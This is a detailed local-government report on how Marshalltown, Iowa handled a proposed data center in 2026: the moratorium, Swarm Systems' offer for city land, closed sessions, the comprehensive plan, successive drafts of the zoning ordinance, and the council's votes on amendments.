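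Schlesinger's principle is easiest to apply to a substation or a power line that serves one building. Power plants and long-distance lines serve everyone, so regulators have to decide how to divide their cost. Miller argued that new investment improves the grid for all customers "because the system is shared," but sharing also makes it harder to show that a data center has paid for everything built because of it. Regulators aim to follow Schlesinger's principle, but whether they succeed depends on the rates and contracts that Alliant and the commission settle on, which nobody put before the council in June or July.

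The rate promise also covers only base rates, and utilities usually pass on fuel costs separately. Miller said the promise would end in 2030, while Councilor Greg Nichols, who had corresponded with Alliant, said 2029. Even on Atefi's best schedule, Swarm would not be operating until the end of 2028, so the promise would cover only the first year or two of operation. The building is meant to last for decades and would run mostly under rates that Alliant has not yet set.

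### The offer for the land

Swarm had made its first offer on July 21, five weeks before Atefi's presentation. The terms became public in September, after the offer expired. The Times-Republican's *Prospective data center developer offered over $1.1 million for city-owned land* (2026) reports that the company offered $1,113,200 for about 29.33 acres, and about a month later offered the same amount for 21.77 acres, with the sale to close by March 31, 2027.

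The newspaper reported Swarm's first offer as $40,000 an acre, but the total divided by the acreage is about $37,950. Boost Run, which had offered to buy a lot in the same park in 2024, agreed to $37,000 an acre. Swarm's first offer was close to that price, and its second, at about $51,135 an acre, was 38 percent above it.

Under the offer, Swarm would have to buy only if the moratorium had ended without being replaced, the zoning allowed the project, and the company had every discretionary approval it needed, including any special use permit. The city also had to have adopted data center rules "acceptable to Buyer in Buyer's sole and absolute discretion."

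Atefi told the council in August that he was asking only for a chance to "adhere to whatever standards you set." That is consistent with the condition, which let Swarm walk away from rules it disliked but did not exempt it from them. A buyer spending $345 million would want such a clause. But it gave the council conflicting roles, because the council would vote on the new rules and was also the seller, and it would receive the $1.1 million only if the rules suited the buyer.

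Ownership also gave the council power, because the councilors could refuse the sale or attach terms to it. Swarm's application would never have come before them under the old code, since the company wanted no incentives.

On August 24, after Leidinger cleared him to discuss confidential information, Thompson said the city had countered Swarm's offer with one that moved the date past the end of the moratorium. He told the audience that the council was "willing to sell the land" but wanted to wait. Atefi had rejected those terms and made another offer. Thompson suggested that Atefi did not trust the city to keep the land for him, which would fit Atefi's account of what had happened in Marshfield. Mayor Mike Ladehoff then banged his gavel and ended the discussion.

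The project remained a possibility after the offer expired. On December 3, Loras Neuroth, a longtime economic development volunteer, described it as a live opportunity in the Times-Republican's *Opportunity knocks* (2026) and wrote of guardrails that would apply "if a deal is reached." It is unclear whether Swarm has made a new written offer.

### Closed sessions and private meetings

Swarm made its offer for city land on July 21, so Ladehoff may have been thinking of it when he gave Pieri an unexplained "yes" about active applications on July 27. City Administrator Carol Webb said the next day that no one had formally applied, which was accurate because an offer to buy land is not an application. But residents had spent much of the July 27 meeting asking about developers, and no one from the city told them that a data center company had bid for city land.

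At the end of the July 27 meeting, the council voted 5-2 to go into closed session on a real estate matter, with Thompson and Marco Yepez-Gomez opposed. Iowa law allows this only where early disclosure could reasonably be expected to raise the price a public body pays or reduce the price it receives, according to the Iowa Public Information Board's *Dale Alison v. Des Moines County Board of Supervisors*, a report on another county's land sale. A city negotiating with a buyer has a reason to hide the lowest price it would take, but that reason is weaker for a discussion of whether to sell before or after a moratorium, which is a question of policy.

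Yepez-Gomez filed a complaint alleging that the session had violated the open meetings law. The Iowa Public Information Board (2026), the state agency that enforces the law, listed the complaint for acceptance, which opens a case without deciding it. It is unclear whether the board has since ruled.

On August 24 the council tried to hold a closed session on potential litigation, probably because of the complaint. Yepez-Gomez abstained as the "affected party," and the motion failed 4-2. Four votes were two-thirds of those cast, so the requirement must be two-thirds of all seven members, or five votes. A second motion, for a closed session on the real estate, also failed, with Thompson, Mitchell and Yepez-Gomez opposed.

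The council then rejected a public discussion of the land, 2-5. Melisa Fonseca argued that it would weaken the city's negotiating position. Nichols and Schneider, the councilors who had most consistently opposed the moratorium, voted in favor. Yepez-Gomez had asked Atefi earlier in the evening whether he would mind a public discussion of the contract and heard no objection, but voted against holding one.

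Atefi said he would never ask anyone to sign a nondisclosure agreement, but he and John Hall of the Chamber had invited councilors to private one-on-one meetings the week before. Schneider and Nichols accepted. Thompson, Fonseca and Sue Cahill did not reply, and Mitchell declined in writing because he thought all questions belonged "in a public forum." When Mitchell asked on August 24 how he could trust him, Atefi said the public presentation was "more robust" and the meetings had only offered councilors a chance to ask further questions.

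Some city employees had signed nondisclosure agreements with a prospect, which was a different company if Atefi's statement describes his own past practice. Webb confirmed the agreements to Maharry in July without naming the company or the employees. She said the employees had attended a preliminary meeting and signed at the prospect's request, after warning it that the city remained subject to the public records law. She added that, to her knowledge, no elected official had signed. The law limits what the agreements could conceal, since residents could still request the records, but it would not help a resident who did not know which company to ask about.

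### Shady Oaks Road and the comprehensive plan

Swarm's site is inside the city. Residents of Shady Oaks Road, just outside the city to the southeast, feared a different and possibly much larger project. In the Times-Republican's *Hubbell and annexation* (2026), Grieshop described a commercial broker's listing called "Marshall County Data Center," which showed 34 parcels between the city's eastern edge and the road. *Industrial development in rural Marshalltown (Shady Oaks Road)* (Hamilton, 2026) reported that surveyors had been "up and down the road" and that the city had marked the area for annexation and industry. Hamilton wanted zoning that considered the existing rural homes, and said his goal was not to stop development.

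A listing shows that a broker hopes to sell land for a data center, not that a buyer exists. Webb said in July that she knew of no formal annexation application for a data center, and Ender said the same about Shady Oaks a month later. Still, the residents had reason to doubt some of what they had heard. In June, Hall told the council that the proposed projects were all on industrial parcels far from homes. But the Shady Oaks parcels were zoned for agriculture, and Atefi acknowledged that there were homes near the Edgewood site, where he promised as large a buffer as possible.

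The city was involved through its new comprehensive plan, MarshALLtown 2045, a 20-year land-use guide that marks the Shady Oaks area for future industry. The council took up the plan at the end of its August 24 meeting, which lasted more than three and a half hours, after most of the crowd had gone home. Maharry reports in *Council narrowly adopts MarshALLtown 2045 Comprehensive Plan* that Ender said planners had reviewed all land within two miles of the city and proposed leaving most of it unchanged. They had chosen areas for development based on existing utilities and where building was already under way.

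Pieri asked whether the plan could give a data center developer vested rights. "Not unless something's in writing, and nothing's in writing," Ladehoff said. Pieri answered that the council's packet was in writing. Ladehoff was right that the plan gave no vested rights, because a plan for future land use is not a permit, but it did make later steps easier to defend. When Thompson accused the city of spot zoning, which means zoning a small area differently from its surroundings, Ender replied that industrial zoning there would not be spot zoning, partly because it would follow the comprehensive plan.

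Yepez-Gomez asked what would happen to the houses. Ender said that annexed land automatically enters the city as low-density residential, and that owners or the city could then seek to rezone it. This zoning offered limited protection because, under the existing code, a data center could seek a special use permit even in a residential district. Once the moratorium ended, a developer on annexed land would not have needed rezoning unless the new rules required it.

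The council adopted the plan 4-3. Cahill, Fonseca, Nichols and Schneider voted for it, and Mitchell, Thompson and Yepez-Gomez voted against.

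## How the draft ordinance changed, August to October 2026

While the council argued over the moratorium and Swarm's bid for city land, the Planning and Zoning Commission worked on the permanent rules. Clayton Ender presented a first draft on September 17, and the commission sent its final version to the council on October 21. The final version no longer included a special review for large projects, and it had a new clause on cooling that Swarm's chief executive, Amir Atefi, had asked for.

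### Who advised the commission

On July 16, when the commission met to set its schedule, residents started asking who would shape the rules. Annie Grieshop hoped to see planning professionals with no direct ties to the data center industry. Layne Pieri asked the commission to hear opponents if it invited companies that stood to gain. Councilor Marco Yepez-Gomez objected to a role for Alliant Energy because data centers were "a key driver" of its growth, and he suggested professors and environmental advocates instead, the Times Republican reported.

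Chairman Jon Boston wanted Alliant involved because its staff knew state law well. No commissioner rejected the other requests. Ender said the city should invite "everyone" and offered to contact any group that residents named. He and Commissioner Ben Harris-Medina said they would welcome critics.

Both outside speakers at the August work sessions came from utilities. On August 6 Zach Maxfield, general manager of Marshalltown Water Works, said the utility could not supply any customer with more than 100,000 or 200,000 gallons a day. A new treatment plant, due in spring 2028, would add about 2 million gallons a day. Maharry reports in *P&Z Commission recommends approval of comprehensive plan, hears from Alliant* that Kiley Miller of Alliant spoke a week later, explaining how Alliant deals with a prospective data center and repeating its assurances about costs.

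Maharry reported that Ender also asked Iowa's three public universities for guidance and planned to use a data center decision tool from the University of Iowa. This partly met what Yepez-Gomez wanted. But Maharry's accounts of the two sessions mention no professor or environmental advocate speaking, and the critics who spoke were there as members of the public. At the August 6 hearing, Boston interrupted both Pieri and Grieshop to keep them on the subject of the moratorium.

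The commission was short of members. Matthew Brodin resigned the day before that meeting, citing his young family and his workload. He added in his email that he had "become uncomfortable with some of the behind-the-scenes issues surrounding ..." without saying what they were. Patrick Streit, an attorney, withdrew from the August 13 discussion because of a potential conflict of interest, and another member was absent, so four people questioned Miller. Streit abstained again in October.

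### What the commissioners wanted

Boston wanted to limit building size. He said a 500,000-square-foot building would not suit Marshalltown, where he believed the largest building was Emerson's factory, at about 350,000 square feet. Commissioner Steve Valbracht asked whether the city would treat every industrial customer that way because it disliked how a building looked.

Ender and Boston thought the fairest approach was to regulate all heavy users of water and electricity, so that nobody could accuse the city of singling out data centers. A week later, Valbracht replied that general rules could restrict Emerson, Lennox and other companies that wanted to expand. The commission ended up with rules specific to data centers, but in October Valbracht was still asking how many existing industrial properties would fail the new setback and buffer requirements. Ender did not know, but said those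 properties could stay as they were.

In a conversation on August 6, more than two weeks before Atefi's public presentation, Valbracht was not ready to require one type of cooling system. Commissioner Deirdre Gruendler said that if the choice was not simply "open loop bad, closed loop good," the commission would need help drafting a rule that allowed for "shades of gray."

### The roundtable

More than 100 people came to the Veterans Memorial Coliseum on August 27. Ender told them that the city was still gathering information and had not begun preparing regulations. Boston said he would like any data center to use a closed-loop cooling system, which he compared to a car radiator. *Marshalltown residents voice data center questions during well-attended community roundtable* (Bradstream, 2026) lists concerns about noise, drinking water, lithium battery fires and whether an owner could survive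 the collapse of an AI bubble. Lisa McElaney suggested requiring developers to relocate any homeowner within 2,000 feet who wanted to move. Others wanted a ban on foreign ownership and a guarantee of permanent on-site jobs, which a zoning code is poorly suited to provide.

The city may have collected less usable advice than the turnout suggests. Grieshop, who is not sympathetic to the industry, described the evening in the Times Republican's *A summary of the P&Z Community Roundtable* (2026). Ender began without a microphone, and few people could follow him. Each participant had three comment sheets that were not clearly different from one another. People at more tables left their sheets blank or nearly blank than filled them, and many were discussing why the county should have no data centers. Grieshop wrote that the meeting turned into a rally after three or four thoughtful presentations.

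### The September draft

Ender had a draft ready three weeks later. It sorted large developments by size. Any project above set thresholds for floor area and "infrastructure intensity" would need a master development plan and public hearings instead of a staff review. The commission would give final approval to the plan, and the Board of Adjustment would keep its power over permits.

The noise rules mostly followed the city's existing limits, with an added "C level" standard for low-frequency hum. Operators could run backup generators only in real emergencies. According to the Times Republican's *P&Z Commission discusses initial draft of proposed data center regulations* (2026), the commissioners also wanted data centers to connect to the grid and to dig their own wells only under narrow exceptions. The grid requirement would suit Alliant, though Boston had proposed it a week before Miller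 spoke to the commission.

The most detailed account of the early drafts is Pieri's November 2 column in the Times Republican, *What happened to Marshalltown's data center ordinance?* (2026), which is based on the commission's packets and minutes. Pieri called the drafts "actually pretty good." They classed any data center above 60,000 square feet as a "Regional" development. Separate triggers applied to projects that put heavy demands on infrastructure, including one for 75,000 gallons a day of non-domestic water.

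A sufficiently large or demanding project needed a Master Development Plan, which required a public hearing. The developer had to describe the site at full buildout, not only the first building, and cover utilities, transportation, environmental conditions, emergency services and later phases. The early drafts also required a decommissioning plan that specified who would remove the equipment and restore the site after a closure, what the work would cost and where the money would come from.

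Pieri is not neutral, because he had campaigned for the moratorium. But Ender's September description of the draft matches Pieri's on the size classes, the infrastructure thresholds, the plan, the hearing and the C-weighted noise standard. This report relies on Pieri's reading of the packets for the figures of 60,000 square feet and 75,000 gallons and for the decommissioning plan.

A project above the thresholds could still go ahead after more scrutiny. At 125,000 square feet, Swarm's building would have been more than twice the size of the smallest Regional development. It would have used far less water than the 75,000-gallon trigger if Atefi's estimate of under 1,400 gallons a day was right. The trigger still mattered for the city, because it was between 38 and 75 percent of the most that Maxfield said he could supply to a single customer.

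### What changed

Residents could see the draft on October 1, when the city put displays on the Coliseum wall for an hour at noon and an hour in the evening. The displays covered water, power, noise and the proposed overlay districts, according to the Times Republican's *A chance to weigh in* (2026). The largest deletion from the draft came after these sessions.

| Provision | Earlier text | Text sent to the council | When it changed | Stated reason |
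|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large projects | Master Development Plan with a public hearing | No separate review based on size | After October 8 | Workload, legal limits and a "false expectation" |
| Closure | Funded decommissioning plan | Apparently none | Unclear | Unclear |
| Low-frequency noise | Numerical C-weighted limits | No C-weighted figures | By October 8 | Unclear |
| Cooling | Water-conserving technology, with no continuous once-through cooling | Closed loop as the primary system, with adiabatic cooling allowed as a supplement | Apparently by October 8 | Atefi's request |
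| Eligible zoning | General industrial, general commercial and public institutional were all under consideration | General industrial, or an overlay district | October 15 | Unclear |
| Distance from homes to noisy equipment | 300 feet | 600 feet, or as little as 300 with a supporting noise study | Apparently between October 15 and 26 | A commissioner had asked for more |

The evidence that the decommissioning plan was removed is a letter from Amber Lawthers, a resident who attended the October meetings. In *Marshalltown's future has been sold out* (2026), published in the Times Republican on October 27, she listed decommissioning plans and size limits among the roundtable ideas missing from the proposed rules. The plan may have been removed along with the wider review, since both concerned a project's whole life, but Pieri describes them separately.

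Removing the C-weighted figures left the gap in the decibel limit that Ender himself had pointed out at the roundtable. Such figures are open to practical objections, because trucks, trains and wind also produce low-frequency sound, but without them an inspector has no number to measure a hum against.

Two of the changes favored residents. Data centers had previously been eligible in every district, but the October text limited them to general industrial land and the overlay, after the commissioners agreed on October 15 to remove general commercial and public institutional zoning. Annexed land enters the city as low-density residential, so a developer on Shady Oaks Road would now need the council to approve a rezoning or an extension of the overlay, as well as the annexation. Gruendler said she felt "heartache" about annexing that land before the city had used the land it already had.

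At the same meeting Harris-Medina wanted data centers to be farther from homes than the draft's 30-foot setback from a residential property line. He also wanted to increase the 300-foot setback for noisy equipment, according to the Times Republican's *P&Z Commission sends some data center regulation recommendations on to council* (2026). By October 26 the draft set the distance for generators and outdoor cooling equipment at 600 feet, but a developer with a favorable noise study could reduce it to 300.

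### Why the commission dropped the Master Development Plan

Pieri reports that around the time of their October 8 meeting, the commissioners raised concerns that the plan would create a lot of work, that the law limited what that type of review could decide, and that a hearing might give residents a "false expectation" about the commission's power.

The second and third concerns are related. A body that reviews a project against written standards generally has to approve it if it meets them all, however many residents object. Residents might spend an evening arguing against a data center, then learn that the commissioners could not have refused it. The September draft would also have given the commission the final decision on these plans, whereas it only makes recommendations on special use permits.

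These are reasonable objections to the hearing but weaker objections to the plan. Even if nobody could vote a project down because of it, a developer's account of full buildout would have shown the city whether a modest first building was the start of a campus, and whether the roads, pipes and fire service could cope with the rest. The commission could have explained the limits of its authority at the start of each hearing, or kept the plan and had staff review it without a hearing.

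The argument about false expectations also depends on residents having another hearing to attend. They would have one in the general industrial district, where a data center would still need a special use permit. On October 15 Ender explained that a project in the overlay, by contrast, would get administrative approval, meaning that staff would check it against the written standards without a public hearing. With the Master Development Plan also gone, a data center of any size could have won approval there without a hearing.

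### The overlay and the final vote

The commission met again on October 21 to settle the wording on permits and the boundaries of the overlay. Nobody spoke at the hearing on the main ordinance, and the commission recommended it 5-0, with Streit abstaining and Valbracht absent.

The revised overlay ran south from a field just north of the water tower on 18th Avenue to Iowa Avenue. It also included undeveloped industrial parcels north of Marion Street in the Edgewood Industrial Park, according to the Times Republican's *P&Z Commission sends final data center recommendations on to city council* (2026). The owners of Diamond Roots LLC, who farm west of 18th Avenue, wrote that they had received notice too late for a full review. They asked the commission to postpone the hearing and study the effects on farming. Lawthers wanted the overlay deleted, arguing that this would not prohibit development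 and would be fairer to both sides.

Swarm wanted to build in the Edgewood park, so its site was probably inside the overlay. In August the project needed a special use permit. Under the September draft, its size would also have required a Master Development Plan and a public hearing. By late October, city staff could approve the building if the council adopted the overlay. The council would still have had some control, because the city owns the Edgewood lots and, as Ender pointed out on October 26, cannot sell them without a council vote (Times Republican, *Council votes down amendments on data center water usage rules*, 2026).

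### The cooling clause

The early cooling rule broadly required water-conserving technology and banned continuous once-through cooling, in which a plant draws in water, uses it once and discharges it. It did not mention adiabatic cooling, which evaporates water instead of discharging it. A developer who wanted to use adiabatic equipment on hot days would have had to persuade the city that the equipment counted as water-conserving.

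The later version settled the cooling question in the developer's favor. Ender told the council on October 26 that data centers would have to use closed-loop cooling as their primary method but could add adiabatic cooling as a supplement, according to the Times Republican's *Council considers data center regulations, proposed amendments* (2026). The rule for the main system became stricter, since "closed loop" is more specific than the earlier wording, "water-conserving."

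According to Pieri, Ender acknowledged at the same meeting that the city had added the adiabatic provision at Atefi's request. Pieri says the newspaper reported the same exchange. Lawthers also heard it, and in her letter she accused the city of letting a developer from elsewhere write the rules while it discarded residents' comments. She told readers to check the recording of the meeting.

The amount of water the clause would allow depends on the meaning of "supplemental," and neither Pieri nor Ender mentioned a limit on hours or gallons. Evaporating a gallon of water removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a hypothetical 50-megawatt data center cooled only by evaporation would use about 20,000 gallons an hour. At that rate, it would use Atefi's estimate for a whole year, 500,000 gallons, in 25 hours. Real adiabatic systems use less because they only assist the main cooling, but at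 that scale 500,000 gallons would still be enough for only occasional use. Nothing in Ender's summary would have held Swarm to the estimate. The 75,000-gallon trigger might have applied to heavy use on hot days, but it had no effect without the Master Development Plan.

Ender defended the ordinance by saying that the city had consulted widely, through public hearings, the roundtable and the open house, and that the rules did not concern any particular project. He had also been open about wanting developers' advice, telling the council on August 10 that the city could "invite developers to be part of the process," according to Citizen Portal. There is a sound case for this, since a city that writes technical rules needs to know whether companies can comply with them. Adiabatic cooling can also reduce a data center's electricity use on the hottest days, when the grid is under most strain.

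The weak point is the late disclosure of Atefi's request. He had a more direct interest in the rules than an ordinary industry adviser, because his company, Swarm, had made a bid for city land that depended on rules it found acceptable. That offer had expired by October, but Swarm was still a prospective developer. Residents learned of the request five days after the commission voted. It is unclear whether the commissioners knew about it when they voted.

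Lawthers goes beyond the evidence when she says Atefi wrote the clause. Pieri, who is just as critical of the city, says only that Atefi requested it. Lawthers's charge that a developer had "bought out" the regulations would need proof of an exchange, and she offers none. The commissioners' doubts in August about requiring a single cooling system are also a plausible reason for accepting the change on its merits, although Swarm had already made its first offer by then.

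There is also no evidence that Atefi asked for the other deletions. Dropping the Master Development Plan probably helped Swarm more than the cooling clause did, but the commissioners gave their own reasons for dropping it. The removal of the noise figures and decommissioning plan is harder to judge because no reason was stated. Residents could request Atefi's correspondence with city staff under the public records law to see what else he asked for.

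## Amendments before the council, October 26 and November 9

The council received the commission's proposals on October 26 as separate ordinances. The main one contained the standards for data centers, such as separation distances, buffers and cooling. Several smaller ordinances changed other parts of the city code, and another created the overlay district, where city staff could approve a data center without a public hearing. Each ordinance needed three readings, so the council could pass one and delay or defeat another.

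The Times Republican reported that under the text Clayton Ender presented that night, a data center's size did not affect the kind of approval it needed. A small server building on industrial land outside the overlay would have needed a public hearing, but a hundred-acre campus inside the overlay would not. Marco Yepez-Gomez, who represents Ward 1, tried to change this with one of several amendments he brought that night.

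The table gives the yes votes first.

| Meeting | Proposal | Sponsor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 26 | Widen the buffer yard from 100 to 200 yards | Yepez-Gomez | Failed, tally unclear |
| October 26 | Sort data centers by size, and allow hyperscale ones only in the overlay and only with a special use permit | Yepez-Gomez | Withdrawn |
| October 26 | Send the size question back to the commission | Yepez-Gomez | Passed 4-3 (Nichols, Schneider and Thompson against) |
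| October 26 | Two amendments on water and cooling | Unclear, possibly Yepez-Gomez | Failed, tally unclear |
| October 26 | Postpone the main ordinance to November 9 | Unclear | Passed unanimously |
| October 26 | Require data centers to use the public water system (first reading) | Part of the package | Passed 7-0 |
| October 26 | Restrict private wells (first reading) | Part of the package | Apparently passed, tally unclear |
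| October 26 | Create the overlay district (first reading) | Part of the package | Passed 4-3, roll call unclear |
| November 9 | Add emergency response provisions | Mitchell | Failed, tally unclear |
| November 9 | Add community benefit provisions | Unclear | Failed, tally unclear |
| Apparently November 9 | Require a special use permit in the overlay for sites of 40 acres or more, or buildings above one story | Recommended by the commission | In the overlay's terms by November 23, tally unclear |
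| November 9 | Main ordinance (first reading) | Part of the package | Apparently passed, tally unclear |

### The buffer yard

A buffer yard is a strip of land along the edge of a site that separates a project from its neighbors. Yepez-Gomez wanted to widen it from 100 yards to 200, and the council refused.

The effect of that change would have depended on the site's shape and which edges needed a buffer. On a square 40-acre site with a buffer on every side, 100 yards would leave about 12 acres for building, and 200 yards would leave a third of an acre. Swarm Systems' last offer was for 21.77 acres in the Edgewood Industrial Park. If that site were square and buffered on every side, a 100-yard buffer would leave just enough room for the company's 125,000-square-foot building, and a 200-yard buffer would leave no room to build.

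Those figures hold only if the newspaper reported the correct unit. Zoning codes usually measure buffer yards in feet, and a 200-foot buffer would have left Swarm ample room. If the distances were in yards, the amendment would have kept data centers off all but the largest sites, which are where a hyperscale company would build.

### The argument over size

Yepez-Gomez's next amendment divided data centers into small, large and hyperscale. He first proposed sorting them by megawatts, then switched to acreage during the meeting after talking with Jon Boston, the commission's chairman. Hyperscale projects would be allowed only in the overlay, and only with a special use permit.

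Yepez-Gomez said he wanted to promise residents of his ward that nobody would build a hyperscale data center in their backyard, but his amendment could not have guaranteed that. The overlay covered 275 acres in his ward, Ward 1, and 405 acres in Ward 4, according to figures that Councilor Melisa Fonseca gave on November 23, reported by the Times Republican. About 40 percent of the land open to hyperscale projects would therefore have been in his ward. His constituents would have gained a public hearing on projects there, but the Board of Adjustment would still have made the decision.

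Lonnie Hogeland, one of the speakers, thought the city already had rules for such projects. Mark Eaton asked whether the council also opposed large warehouses. That question became harder to answer when Yepez-Gomez dropped megawatts as a measure, since a hyperscale data center differs from a warehouse far more in power demand than in acreage. Annie Grieshop was bothered that the regulations lacked firm requirements.

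Councilor Jeff Schneider liked the ordinance roughly as written and objected to the council "trying to figure this out on the fly," the Times Republican reported. Gary Thompson answered that everyone should be able to propose amendments, because councilors had not been allowed to speak at the commission's meetings. Both he and Yepez-Gomez had spoken to the commission in July, so he presumably meant its later work on the draft. Mayor Mike Ladehoff said he trusted the commission and warned the council not to hurt existing industries with overly restrictive rules. But the size classes applied only to data centers, so they posed little direct risk to the city's manufacturers.

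Yepez-Gomez then withdrew the amendment and moved to send the question of size back to the commission. This addressed Schneider's complaint about drafting rules during a meeting, but Schneider still voted no, along with Thompson and Greg Nichols. The motion passed 4–3, with Sue Cahill, Fonseca, Mark Mitchell and Yepez-Gomez in favor. A motion to reconsider the referral fell short of the supermajority it needed.

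City Administrator Carol Webb said the referral was a large enough change to delay the main ordinance. The council unanimously postponed the ordinance's first reading to November 9.

### Water and cooling

The council also voted down two amendments on water and cooling. Their exact terms are unclear, as are the council's reasons for rejecting them. The votes left the commission's cooling rule in place, including the allowance for adiabatic cooling that Swarm's chief executive had requested.

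The council voted 7-0, with no public comment, for an ordinance requiring data centers to use the public water system, according to the Times Republican's *Council debates, narrowly approves proposed data center overlay district* (2026). A companion ordinance barred anyone in the city from drilling a private well where a connection to the public system was "reasonably available."

Together, the two ordinances would leave Marshalltown Water Works to set the practical limit on a data center's water use. In August the utility had put its maximum for any one customer at 100,000 or 200,000 gallons a day. Unlike a limit in the zoning code, that figure could rise once the utility's new treatment plant opened in 2028.

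The well ordinance affected homeowners too. Fonseca asked whether people who bought a house with a private well would have to switch to the public system, and Ender said they would, within 60 days. He said the purpose was to protect the aquifer and keep control of the city's water source. Fonseca did not think homeowners should have to switch, and suggested that the water utility contact those who had wells. Maggie Valentine, a resident, wanted the rule to cover only businesses. Ladehoff defended the wider rule, warning of bacteria and disease in private wells and citing Iowa's rising cancer rates.

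Valentine's suggestion would have kept most of the protection against a data center drilling its own well. The health argument concerns households, and the council could have considered it separately from rules for data centers.

### The overlay's first approval

The overlay passed its first reading 4-3 near the end of the October 26 meeting, which ran nearly four and a half hours.

The overlay district offered developers faster approval in areas where the city was willing to accept data centers. The council could still refuse to sell a city-owned lot in the Edgewood park, but it had no such control over private land in the overlay's other area, along 18th Avenue. Under the October 26 text, a developer who bought land there could have built a data center of any size without a council vote or a Board of Adjustment hearing.

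Boston and Layne Pieri both commented on the overlay that night. In a written comment that the city clerk read aloud, Pieri said the ordinance did not reflect the public's concerns and urged the city to extend the moratorium. He also criticized the city for relying too heavily on people who stood to benefit from data centers. Another resident, Dave Schultz, called the projects "billionaires trying to kill us."

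The overlay had a margin of one vote, so losing any supporter would defeat it. The council voted it down on November 23.

### How 80 acres became 40

The commission took up the size question at a special meeting on November 3. Boston had spoken with Yepez-Gomez the previous week and thought they had reached a reasonable compromise. Any site of 80 acres or more would need a special use permit even inside the overlay, while smaller sites there would still need only administrative approval.

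Ender preferred acreage to megawatts because staff can verify a lot's size more easily than electricity figures from a third party. He estimated that data centers typically draw 0.5 to 3.5 megawatts per acre, according to the Times Republican's *P&Z Commission recommends lowering special use permit threshold for data center projects* (2026). The 15-megawatt project that Boost Run proposed in 2024 fits that range, at about 2 megawatts per acre. Acreage is a poor guide to power demand, however, since by his estimate an 80-acre site could draw from 40 to 280 megawatts.

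Boston suggested lowering the threshold to 50 or 60 acres. Commissioner Ben Harris-Medina wanted 30 acres or 80,000 square feet of building. He compared the proposal with the local Walmart, on 25 acres, and the former Emerson data center on Governor Road, on 12.4 acres. Boston and Harris-Medina agreed that a second story should also trigger a permit, and Boston moved to set the limit at 50 acres or more than one story. He reduced the acreage to 40 at Harris-Medina's urging, and the commission recommended that figure after about 40 minutes of discussion.

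Ender estimated that a site just below the new limit could still draw up to 140 megawatts. Yepez-Gomez had therefore accepted a much weaker rule than the one he wanted the commission to consider in June, a ban on data centers above 10 megawatts.

The 40-acre rule restored some of the review that the commission had removed in October, but it applied to fewer projects. The early drafts had classed any data center above 60,000 square feet as a "Regional" development, according to Pieri's November 2 column. Under the November rule, a one-story building covering a quarter of a 39-acre site could still have avoided a hearing, even though it would have about 425,000 square feet, seven times the earlier threshold and more than Emerson's factory.

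Harris-Medina's proposed floor-area limit of 80,000 square feet would have disqualified Swarm's project from administrative approval, because its planned one-story building was well above that size. Its site, at 22 to 29 acres, was below even his proposed 30-acre limit, so without the floor-area limit the project would still have qualified if its lot was in the overlay. It is unclear why the commission left out the floor-area limit. Ender's estimate would put the power demand of a 22-acre site between 11 and 76 megawatts, though the estimate is for data centers in general, not Swarm's design.

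The 40-acre limit appears to have been the main change to the overlay before November 23. By then, the overlay allowed approval by right only for a one-story project on less than 40 acres, the Times Republican's *Council narrowly votes to eliminate data center overlay zoning district* (2026) reported. A developer might have tried to avoid the limit by starting with one small site and adding a neighboring one later, and it is unclear whether the ordinance would have counted the two together. The Master Development Plan in the early drafts had dealt with that problem.

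### Testimony from Fairfax

Dan Wozniak and Cindy Anderson, city council members from Fairfax, a small suburb of Cedar Rapids, addressed the Marshalltown council on November 9. Wozniak spoke against data centers and Alliant Energy, and Anderson expressed similar views, according to the Times Republican's *Marshalltown data center debate rages on during latest council meeting* (2026). Construction in Cedar Rapids had affected their community.

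Their visit showed a drawback of "the Cedar Rapids model," which Ladehoff had recommended in June. Under that model, a city negotiates with each developer, and neighboring towns take no part. The residents of Shady Oaks Road had a similar problem, because they could not vote for the council that might annex the land beside them.

John Hall had presented the 10 to 12 years of construction as a benefit for local tradespeople, but it would also disrupt nearby residents' lives throughout.

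The comparison is weaker for a project like Swarm's, because the QTS campus in Cedar Rapids has more than 22 times Swarm's planned floor area. Wozniak's and Anderson's accounts were better evidence of how a hyperscale campus might affect its neighbors than of how one building in an industrial park might. The 40-acre limit reflected the same distinction by requiring a hearing for larger projects.

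### Emergency response and community benefits

After a recess, the council took up Mitchell's amendment on emergency response. Residents at the August roundtable had worried about lithium battery fires, and Mitchell wanted the fire chief to tell the public directly that the fire department had proper protocols.

Chief Christopher Cross said the zoning ordinance did not need to list the requirements "because it already exists" in the International Fire Code, which the city had adopted. He added that the city's fire marshal, Josh Warnell, was president of the Iowa Fire Marshals Association and that the department could consult others in the state on difficult questions. When a resident, Tim Bradbury, asked whether the department would need more equipment for a data center fire, Cross joked that it would need another station, 24 more people and another ladder truck, then said it needed nothing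 more.

Boston also saw no need for the amendment, because the commission had tried not to repeat language from other codes. Repetition can cause trouble if the city later updates one code and forgets the other. Mitchell offered to withdraw the motion, but the council voted it down, according to the Times Republican's *Council votes down emergency response, community benefit amendments for data centers* (2026).

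Mitchell had largely achieved his stated purpose by getting Cross to explain the fire code in public. But the vote left open how emergency services would cope with a whole campus at full buildout. A fire code sets requirements for a building, and the Master Development Plan, which would also have covered the campus as a whole, had been abandoned. Cross's assurance about equipment is useful evidence for a project of Swarm's size, but he did not say how large a data center he had in mind.

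The council also defeated the community benefit amendment, whose sponsor and terms are unclear. Under such provisions, a developer usually gives the surrounding area something, such as money for local services, in return for approval. In Marshalltown, this requirement could have faced the same legal problem that stopped the June policy on development agreements.

### Back to first reading

Because the main ordinance's first reading was postponed to November 9, the second reading would ordinarily fall on November 23 and the third in December. To finish on November 23 as planned, the council would have to waive a reading.

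On November 9 City Attorney Steve Leidinger advised the council that the changes were substantial enough to return the ordinance to first reading. The new size limit is the clearest example of such a change. The required votes are meant to give councilors and the public repeated chances to consider the text that becomes law, and earlier votes serve that purpose less well if the council rewrites the ordinance midway.

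Leidinger may have meant by this advice that the November 9 vote should count as the first reading of the revised text, making November 23 the proper date for the second. Or he may have meant that the council needed to start again at its next meeting because of changes it made on November 9. Pieri took the second view, and on November 23 he asked Leidinger why the council was considering a second reading after his advice. It is unclear how Leidinger answered. The council went ahead with the second reading.

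If Pieri was right, the council could have fixed the problem by treating the November 23 vote as the first reading and holding one more vote later. It usually meets on the second and fourth Mondays of the month, so it could have held the remaining readings on December 14 and 28, or finished on January 11 if it skipped the meeting after Christmas. All of those dates fall before January 22, the latest the council could extend the moratorium. An extra reading would have delayed the ordinance by a few weeks and removed a possible ground for challenging it in court.

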